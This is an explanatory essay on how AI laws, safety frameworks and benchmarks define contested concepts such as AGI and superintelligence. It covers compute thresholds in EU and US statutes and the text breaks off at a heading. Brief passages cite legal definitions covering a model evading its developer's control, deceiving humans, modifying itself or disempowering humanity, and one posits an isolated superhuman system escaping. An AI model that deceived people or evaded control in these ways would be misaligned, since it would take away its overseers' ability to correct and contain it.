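# How AI laws, safety frameworks, benchmarks and forecast questions define contested concepts

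## What it takes to make a contested concept checkable

A concept is contested when informed people disagree about how to use it properly. Superintelligence, autonomy and personhood are examples, as is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with a human's breadth of ability. Philosophers can leave these disagreements open, but an institution that relies on such a concept must eventually decide whether a particular system counts. This is true of a legislature that wants to regulate superintelligence, a company that has promised extra safeguards for autonomous systems, a research group that publishes a score for general intelligence, and a forecasting website that grades predictions of when AGI will arrive.

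Operationalizing a contested concept means turning it into a criterion, a stated condition that someone can check against evidence. The criterion often relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what people mean by the concept. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a common proxy for the model's capability. A threshold is the value or level at which a case meets the criterion.

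### Ambiguity, vagueness and contestedness

Someone who doubted the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived could have been objecting to several quite different things.

People may also disagree about a claim because a word in it is ambiguous, meaning it has several senses. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight notions of "generality" in machine learning. These include the variety of tasks a system can do, whether developers could train it for any task at all, and how well it handles data unlike its training data. A system can have one of these without the others. Separating the senses and naming each one resolves the ambiguity.

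Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". If a series of systems beat people at 40 percent of such work, then 41, then 42, nobody could point to the step at which AGI begins, but people could stipulate one. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) does this for "tall" by supposing that everyone agrees to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres.

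Agreeing on a concept's meaning and setting a threshold for it don't settle a dispute over what matters, which is what makes the concept contested. If everyone agreed to define AGI in terms of paid work and to draw the line at half of it, the AI researcher François Chollet would still object. His proposal doesn't involve paid work, and says that AGI arrives when people can no longer devise benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that disagreements about AGI reflect conflicting values, and they advise researchers to stop treating it as the field's overriding goal. Unlike a researcher, a judge who has to apply a statute usually can't set a contested term aside.

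The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account of such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with art, democracy, social justice and religion in mind. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, where each team bowls in its own style, one for speed, another for direction. Play never stops, there are no points or officials, and the title belongs to whichever team plays best. At any moment, everyone accepts the team with the largest and loudest crowd as the "effective" champion. But the other supporters still call their own teams the champions, because they sincerely think those teams are playing better.

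In Gallie's account, people use an essentially contested concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party also knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some grasp of their criteria. Gallie saw that a merely confused word, with two ideas under one label, might meet all these conditions, so he added two more. All users must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or develops that exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

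AGI comfortably meets the early conditions, and the human mind could serve as its exemplar. It looks weak on the condition about rivalry, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that talk of AGI worsens existing problems with bad science. The concept may well be partly contested and partly just confused. A drafter needs to know which part is causing trouble, because more careful wording only helps with the confusion.

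Gallie also thought that a points system would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to run in his championship, because no general principle could weigh an advance in speed against an advance in direction. A compute threshold or a benchmark score is a points system applied to a contested concept. It can settle which AI systems officially qualify or rank highest, but people still argue about which ones best fit the concept.

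### Cases that nobody foresaw

A definition can give a clear answer in every case its writers considered and still not settle a new one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in 1945. As Shapiro and Roberts explain it, a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. For example, it might be unclear whether "cat" would still apply to next door's cat if it grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, or whether "gold" would apply to a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, since nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from.

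Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold" because they think science will eventually discover their boundaries. The same reasoning would apply to "AGI" only if general intelligence turned out to be a single natural thing, which is part of what people dispute.

The most useful example for AI is "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word worked well while the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. Once technology separated these roles, asking which woman was the "real" mother became fruitless. The term "AGI" similarly presupposes that certain abilities occur together. In people, the ability to pass a medical examination comes with the ability to remember last week's patient and to learn a new job over a few months. A machine could pass the examination without having the other two abilities, and there is no settled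 usage for whether to call it AGI. Speakers can then decide whether the word applies to the new case, let it take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture will remain whichever they choose.

The standard example in law is a rule forbidding vehicles in a park, which Hart (1958) discusses in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart calls such debatable cases the penumbra around a core of settled meaning, and somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, he explains that legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have never fully settled their own aim. A council that bans vehicles has chosen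 quiet over cars, but if it never considered a child's electric toy car, whoever rules on the toy is the first to choose between the toy and quiet.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller doubted that the rule kept it out, and thought that nobody could tell without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that this is an attack on Hart's core, since Fuller would have had little quarrel with the penumbra. Both examples call for discretion, the decider's freedom to fill a criterion's gaps or to depart from its letter. Allowing the truck means overruling the plain meaning of "vehicle", which is a much larger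 power to give the decider than filling the gap in the toy car case.

### Rules and standards

Drafters can choose how much of a definition to leave to later judgment. They can write a rule that fixes in advance what counts, such as any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or a standard that someone must interpret afterwards, such as any model that poses an unreasonable risk.

Hart's chapter says a fixed rule works where one easily identified feature matters so much that few accompanying circumstances would change anyone's mind. A rule against killing works this way, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence. Careful driving depends more on circumstances. "Stop, look and listen" is usually good advice, but not when a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Courts therefore ask whether the driver took reasonable care, and drivers may learn only afterwards that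 they fell short. As a middle course, a legislature can require something general, such as a "fair rate", and have an agency work out what that means for each industry before anyone faces a penalty. Louis Kaplow later analysed the choice between rules and standards in economic terms.

AI definitions fit Hart's test badly. No single feature matters most in AGI the way death does in killing, and the line isn't an arbitrary convention like driving on the left, where any choice works as long as everybody knows it. A fixed number for AGI therefore risks what *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes as settling questions in advance "but also in the dark". The argument for using a number anyway is that a developer can check it before spending the money, while a standard is only as reliable as the person who applies it.

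### When the test becomes the definition

The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures in his laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down, so it was unclear what "pressure" meant at those levels. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, he wrote in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it. On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts. They can share a name for convenience if the two methods give the same numbers wherever both work.

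Carl Hempel objected that this would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end, whereas scientists want a few that fit together. Donald Gillies noticed that if a test defines a concept, the test is automatically valid. A benchmark that defined AGI could never be wrong about AGI, and two benchmarks with opposite verdicts would not contradict each other. Bridgman later conceded that his statement went too far, but his worry about range is still a good one, because exams written for humans have been checked only on humans.

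In Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, from 1950, the drafter proposes an exact concept (the explicatum) to replace an inexact one (the explicandum). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (roughly, used in many general laws or theorems) and simple. Because the old concept is inexact, no replacement can capture it exactly, so none is simply correct. The encyclopedia's example is the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which requires a body to orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Under this definition, Pluto is no longer a planet, but the other eight still are.

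Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because exact scientific concepts don't solve the original puzzle. This objection is less damaging for people who have to make decisions than for philosophers. A regulator who defines advanced AI by training compute needs a definition that works for regulation, and critics can judge it on that. But it is a mistake to treat the result as settling the original question, and to announce that a system "is" or "is not" AGI based on whether it met someone's threshold.

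Psychologists wanted to measure things like anxiety without treating a questionnaire score as anxiety itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Construct validity comes into question whenever no available measure is fully adequate. For example, an experimenter can define hunger as hours since feeding, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will object that this ignores how much energy the animal has used.

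Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a hypothetical test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an examination. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, so anxiety looks like a much better explanation than ambition. As Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network*, Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a concept its nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful".

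A measure can become more reliable than the judgment first used to validate it. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch, and the kinetic theory of heat explained why, so today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this a bootstraps effect, and one could hope for the same with AI benchmarks.

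There are two reasons for caution. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that even in psychology, few researchers have followed the 1955 advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. The second reason is that the thermometer only had to track heat, whereas a verdict about AGI has to combine several abilities. Evidence of this kind could show that a benchmark measures memory or reasoning, but not how much memory should count towards that verdict, which is the contested part.

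### The five parts of an operational definition

A usable operational definition needs five parts. The table illustrates them with the example of Hart's park, using invented details in the right-hand column.

| Part | What it settles | Vehicles in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | What people care about | Vehicles, as things that spoil the quiet |
| Criterion | The condition a case must meet | It has a motor and can carry a person |
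| Admissible evidence | What the decider may look at | Whatever the keeper can see at the gate |
| Decider | Who applies the criterion | The keeper, then a magistrate on appeal |
| Fallback | What happens when no answer emerges | It stays outside until the council rules |

A definition can easily include a concept and a criterion without a way to check the criterion. OpenAI's phrase about economically valuable work, taken by itself, is an example. Payroll statistics, a benchmark of office tasks and a survey of employers could each give a different result under the same wording, and the phrase doesn't specify who would choose among them.

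The fallback deserves more thought than it tends to get, because a case can lack an answer either when the facts are unclear or when they are clear but the criterion does not fit them. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to distinguish what a word's meaning settles from what anyone can find out. Drafters can make the same mistake. Better evidence will help a keeper who cannot see whether a machine has a motor, but it will not settle whether the criterion covers a toy car.

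### Two errors and what they cost

A criterion produces a false positive when it counts a case it should not, and a false negative when it misses a case it should count. Under the invented park criterion, the war memorial is a false positive and a deafening model airplane is a false negative. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Reducing both takes a better proxy, better evidence or a decider with some discretion.

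A contested concept has no agreed list of right answers to check against, but its application can instead be judged by the purpose for which whoever is applying it needs the concept. What counts as an error therefore depends on the setting. A compute threshold may be good enough to decide who must file a report but useless as a test of intelligence.

In a law, a false positive imposes duties and penalties on people the legislators didn't mean to cover, and a false negative leaves the harm unregulated. People also need to know in advance how the law applies to them, which is a reason to accept a cruder criterion than a scientist would.

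A company's safety framework is its published plan for handling dangerous models. It sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. One reason to set these thresholds low is that a false negative may put a dangerous model into the world, and the company may not be able to take it back, whereas a false positive wastes time and money. But the company pays for false positives itself, while outsiders suffer much of the harm from false negatives, so it can have an incentive to set the thresholds higher.

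A benchmark can overstate or understate what a system can do. Neither error carries a criminal penalty, but both mislead readers. A graded score makes both less serious because it avoids a single cut-off. Overstatement is still probably more common, because top scores bring money and reputation, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, and developers have little reason to look for mistakes that raise their scores.

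For a forecast question, the two errors are about equally bad, since each rewards the forecasters who were wrong over those who were right. Forecasters most need a verdict that matches what they could reasonably have understood when they made their predictions. Unlike a court trying a defendant, a forecasting platform can also close the question without scoring anyone.

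## Compute, revenue and harm thresholds in AI law

Some legislators want extra safety duties for the most capable AI models, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers have to plan their training compute in advance, so a law can use a compute threshold instead. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all chosen one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that listing every ability that makes a model general-purpose was not feasible. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable approach for now, since compute combines model size and the amount of data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has similar aims (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database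 of AI laws). The state department that reviews the law's definitions must aim for ones that people can apply early and simply, and verify from outside the company.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this standard to rise as models improve. The European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text of July 2026) adds a rule to the standard by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

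A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It can argue at the same time that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or forecasts of them. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. Promising good safeguards doesn't support the argument, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk and not as evidence that there is none.

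The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. Officials can therefore correct both false positives and false negatives if somebody brings the case to their attention.

The guidelines add two figures, which are not binding but indicate how the Commission will enforce the Act. Under one of them, a model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as "not an absolute rule", and the guidelines give exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose.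 A music generator that sings lyrics counts as producing speech, but it isn't general-purpose either. Like Fuller's truck, these models fit the rule's wording but not its purpose, and the Commission follows the purpose.

The other figure concerns companies that modify someone else's model. A company takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever puts a model on the market, if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, it compares its modification with a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

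### Three American laws with the same numbers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU figure. According to the law firm McDermott's commentary *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, this number matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

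New York adopted the same figures only after amending its law. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 used the cost of computing to decide which developers it covered, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that test with $500 million in revenue. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls its thresholds "materially identical" to those in the other two states. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

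A frontier developer's duties depend partly on its revenue. In all three states, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clauses, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could therefore train a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties, and in those two states it would not face these fines for ignoring them.

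The three laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

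Unlike the compute threshold, these harm figures concern incidents that haven't happened, so the developer has to judge whether the risk of one is foreseeable and material. That standard covers how likely the harm must be, while the figures cover only how severe. The figures also apply to each incident separately, with the odd result that a model expected to contribute to 40 deaths in each of ten attacks would fall outside the definition, unless a single attack also did a billion dollars of damage.

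### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

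A model with a trillion parameters (10^12), trained on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67×10^13), gives

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.67×10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

That is almost exactly the American threshold. The same model would reach the EU's 10^25 after a tenth of the data.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, a smaller model can exceed the threshold for general-purpose models when a larger one does not. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP, below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP, above it.

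The formula holds only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so the full parameter count would give far too high a figure. The Commission also accepts an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. It allows either estimate to be off by up to 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 9×10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that used 1.1×10^25, which is above the threshold. The American acts don't specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

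### What goes into the count

Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. All four laws count fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but they differ on what happens when another company does it. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9×10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2×10^25. In the EU, the second company does not become the provider, because it has used less than a third of the original compute. In California and New York, the combined 1.1×10^26 seems to make the result a frontier model. But both states define a frontier developer by the compute that a person "has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used enough on its own. On a literal reading, neither would be a frontier developer, even though the model would be a frontier model.

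Synthetic data, which one model generates for training another, can take a great deal of computing. Producing ten trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter dense model takes about 2×10^25 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, which is twice the EU threshold. The Commission counts this computing unless the data are publicly accessible, and it includes samples the developer discards. The American acts don't mention synthetic data. They list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, and it is arguable whether generating the data is part of the run.

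Distillation trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate an existing model. The guidelines do not require developers to count the compute that went into the existing model. This rule has a practical rationale, since otherwise the same large training run would be added to the total of every model distilled from it. But the new model can inherit much of the existing model's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so distillation is one of the clearest cases in which counted compute is a poor guide to capability.

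None of the four laws counts the computing a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models improve their answers by working through many more tokens before they reply. A commenter on the forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* observes that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability, but no longer is because of reasoning models. A single answer still takes little computing compared with training. A million-token answer from a trillion-parameter model uses about 2×10^18 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of the American threshold, and that amount would hardly be an obstacle for anyone using a model to design a weapon.

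### How the proxy drifts

Even a perfect count would mean less each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, describes algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed for the same level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 10^26 / 6^t after t years:

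| Years later | Compute for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 FLOP |

The compute needed to train a model of that ability would also fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold after about 15 months. The rate is uncertain, and the title of the forum post on catch-up progress suggests it could be nearer a factor of 60 a year for capabilities that someone has already reached. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to 2.8×10^22 in two years, which is below even the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

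Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a real example. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese frontier model from late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released earlier that year, took 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips. The Commission's hardware method, with the peak speed and 50 percent utilisation from one of its examples, gives about 5×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 5.5×10^25 for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the older Llama model is well above it. Better algorithms, including a mixture-of-experts design, explain much of the difference in compute.

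A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, because cheaper computing lets more developers afford a training run of any given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and they can't all be among the most advanced. The EU can therefore expect both more false positives and more false negatives, and no single change to the threshold would fix both.

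### Frontier models below 10^26

The drift already affects the American laws. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said the same and added that many of the models had used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't omit that stage, which the statutes count. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

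If the figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main duties would cover only models above that threshold. It could release a new model below the threshold without the transparency report required for frontier models. If that model caused a serious incident, California and Illinois would encourage a report but not require one. Under the acts' definition, only a frontier model can pose a "catastrophic risk", so a model below the threshold would not pose one even if it could help someone kill thousands of people.

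California's legislators partly foresaw this, acknowledging in their findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this might call for another law. They don't seem to have expected a leading company's leading models to fall below the threshold before that happened.

The consequences are milder in Europe. A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP is still above the EU threshold, and one trained with 8×10^24 FLOP still counts as having systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models, because exceeding the threshold is only one way to establish systemic risk. Notification is the weak point, because under the guidelines a developer must for now notify the Commission only when a model crosses a compute threshold. Officials would have to find a highly capable model below 10^25 FLOP themselves.

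The disclosure also weakens the claim that anyone can check these numbers. According to Kaplan, outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models. A developer knows its own figure before training starts, but everyone else depends on what it chooses to reveal, unless a regulator can inspect its records.

### Compute as a first filter, and the alternatives

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to identify which developers must look for danger. Testing every model would burden thousands of small developers for little benefit, and counting operations excludes most of them with very little effort. Developers can also estimate the count before training, while they still have time to prepare security and staff. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and, in the EU, can contest the classification.

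That defence depends on what happens to the models the filter misses, since they never reach the careful testing that comes later. The EU can still designate such models, though slowly, while the American states would have to amend the law. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a much bigger problem for the American thresholds than for the European one, even though all of them rest on the same proxy.

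One alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model. The American laws already use revenue as a trigger, but they apply it only after the compute test. A standalone threshold on revenue or research spending would be unaffected by algorithmic progress, so it would cover every leading model from a large company, however efficiently it was trained. It could also rely on company accounts, which auditors already check. But it would cover large firms with harmless models too, and a revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up with no sales until the year after its revenue passed the threshold. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests another company-level threshold, based on all the compute a company devotes to AI development rather than on any one training run.

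Thresholds could also measure capability more directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, though its purpose is to slow AI development, not to decide who must file reports. Private tests would make the score harder to game, and outside evaluators would have access to companies' internal models. The group concedes that this score is also an imperfect proxy for risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. Loss reflects algorithmic improvements that compute doesn't. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so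 two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

No capability measure gives a firm result until the developer has built at least part of the model, which is the problem compute thresholds were meant to avoid. Capability measures therefore seem better suited to supplementing a compute threshold than to replacing it. A law could cover any model above the compute threshold from the start of training, and any other model once it scored as well as those already covered.

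### Changing the numbers

Legislators in all four places knew that their figures would age, and each law has a procedure for reviewing them.

| Law | Who reviews the thresholds | When | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When necessary | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | The legislature |
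| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Yearly, first by 1 January 2029 | The legislature |

The Commission adopts delegated acts under powers in an existing law, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object to them. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt one when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements as a reason. The compute threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the text of July 2026. The Commission can more easily revise the numbers in its own guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the draft guidelines proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. The Commission raised this to 10^23 within months because the smaller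 models behind the lower figure were research projects unlike the ones the Act was meant to cover.

The American reviewers can only make recommendations, except that New York's office may also write rules to implement the act. That power probably doesn't extend to replacing a number in the statute. The New York and Illinois laws call for any "recommended updates", while California's department must consider specifically whether "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier. Illinois will wait longest for its first report, which is due two and a half years after the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it will fall by a factor of almost 90 in that time.

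California's first recommendations are due within a month of Kaplan's disclosure. The simplest response would be to lower the threshold to 10^25, the EU's level. At a rate of sixfold a year, this would offset only about 15 months of progress. It would also cover more developers behind the frontier, although the revenue test would exempt the smaller ones from the heaviest duties.

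## How laws define superintelligence and AI personhood

Legislators can use a compute threshold to regulate powerful AI without describing what it can do, but a ban on superintelligence needs that description because its purpose is to forbid an ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, includes one. It has not become law. Legislators in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah dealt much more briefly with personhood, the legal status of someone who can hold rights and owe duties, by declaring that AI doesn't have it.

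### The wording of the ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets either of two criteria. The first is that it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is that it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

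The wording had apparently changed by the time they introduced the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) likewise reports that a system must exceed human ability. An AI that did a broad range of work as well as people was superintelligent under the summary, but under the later wording it would have to do better than people in more than half of all domains. The later wording is closer to ordinary usage, since people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond AGI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.

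An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, has a narrower definition. It requires both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to the legislative database Congress Docket. A model with superhuman cognitive ability that couldn't work alone for long would not meet this definition, but Sanders and Casar would ban it for its ability alone.

Their bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, it lists six "precursor" characteristics, its term for features of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call mentions three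 more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. A separate provision would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by training compute.

### Three systems against the definition

Suppose an official has to apply these clauses to a pocket calculator, a leading model from 2026, and a hypothetical successor. The successor outperforms the best specialists at every intellectual task, but its developer runs it on isolated computers under close control.

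| Clause | Pocket calculator | 2026 frontier model | Hypothetical successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Yes, at arithmetic | Yes at many tasks, depending on which humans | Yes |
| Across a broad range of domains or tasks | No | Almost certainly | Yes |
| In most domains or tasks | No | Depends on who lists them | Yes |
| Can easily be modified to reach that level | No | Unclear | Already there |
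| Can disempower humanity | No | Probably not, unless "undermining" a government is enough | Possibly, if it got out |
| Displays a precursor trait | No | Yes, by the sponsors' own account | Yes |

The clauses about performance are easy to apply to the calculator and the successor but harder to apply to the frontier model. The first difficulty is the word "human". Models of 2026 write software and solve hard mathematics problems better than most adults, but most adults can do neither. The same model would outperform the leading specialist in each field less often, and that standard combines many people, since no one person is the best at everything.

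Whether a model outperforms people in "most domains" also depends on how someone divides up human thought. If an official lists ten domains and the model beats people in six, including algebra, geometry and statistics, it leads in most of them. If the official merges those three into "mathematics", the model leads in four of eight domains, which is only half. Neither list is wrong. "A broad range" avoids this counting problem, but the official must still decide how broad the range has to be.

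Without the phrase "can easily be modified", a developer could escape the ban by training a model to refuse certain requests, or by leaving out a component that anyone could add later. But the summary doesn't specify who has to find the modification easy. Connecting a model to software that lets it work for days might take its developer an afternoon, while an outsider without access to the model couldn't do it at all. If the developer has published the model's parameters, many outsiders could. The clause will also cover more models without being amended, because more modifications will become easy as AI gets better at AI research.

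Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. An official would have to infer it from tests of separate skills, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and judge whether those skills would be enough together. A developer's controls, such as isolating the successor, probably don't matter under the summary's wording, because the clause concerns what a system is capable of. The sponsors would presumably also argue that isolation can fail. "Undermining" a government is a much lower threshold than disempowering humanity. A model that could break into government networks might meet it, though the sponsors would be unlikely to call that model a superintelligence on this ground alone.

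The precursor traits are the easiest to meet. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players partly by bluffing, which is a way of deceiving humans. Whether the bill would cover Pluribus depends on how the list of traits relates to the general words before it. If every listed trait automatically counts, the program would be illegal. If the trait must also be one that "could lead to" superintelligence in the system at hand, the program would probably be legal, but prosecutors would have to prove in every case that the trait could lead there.

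### The case for breadth

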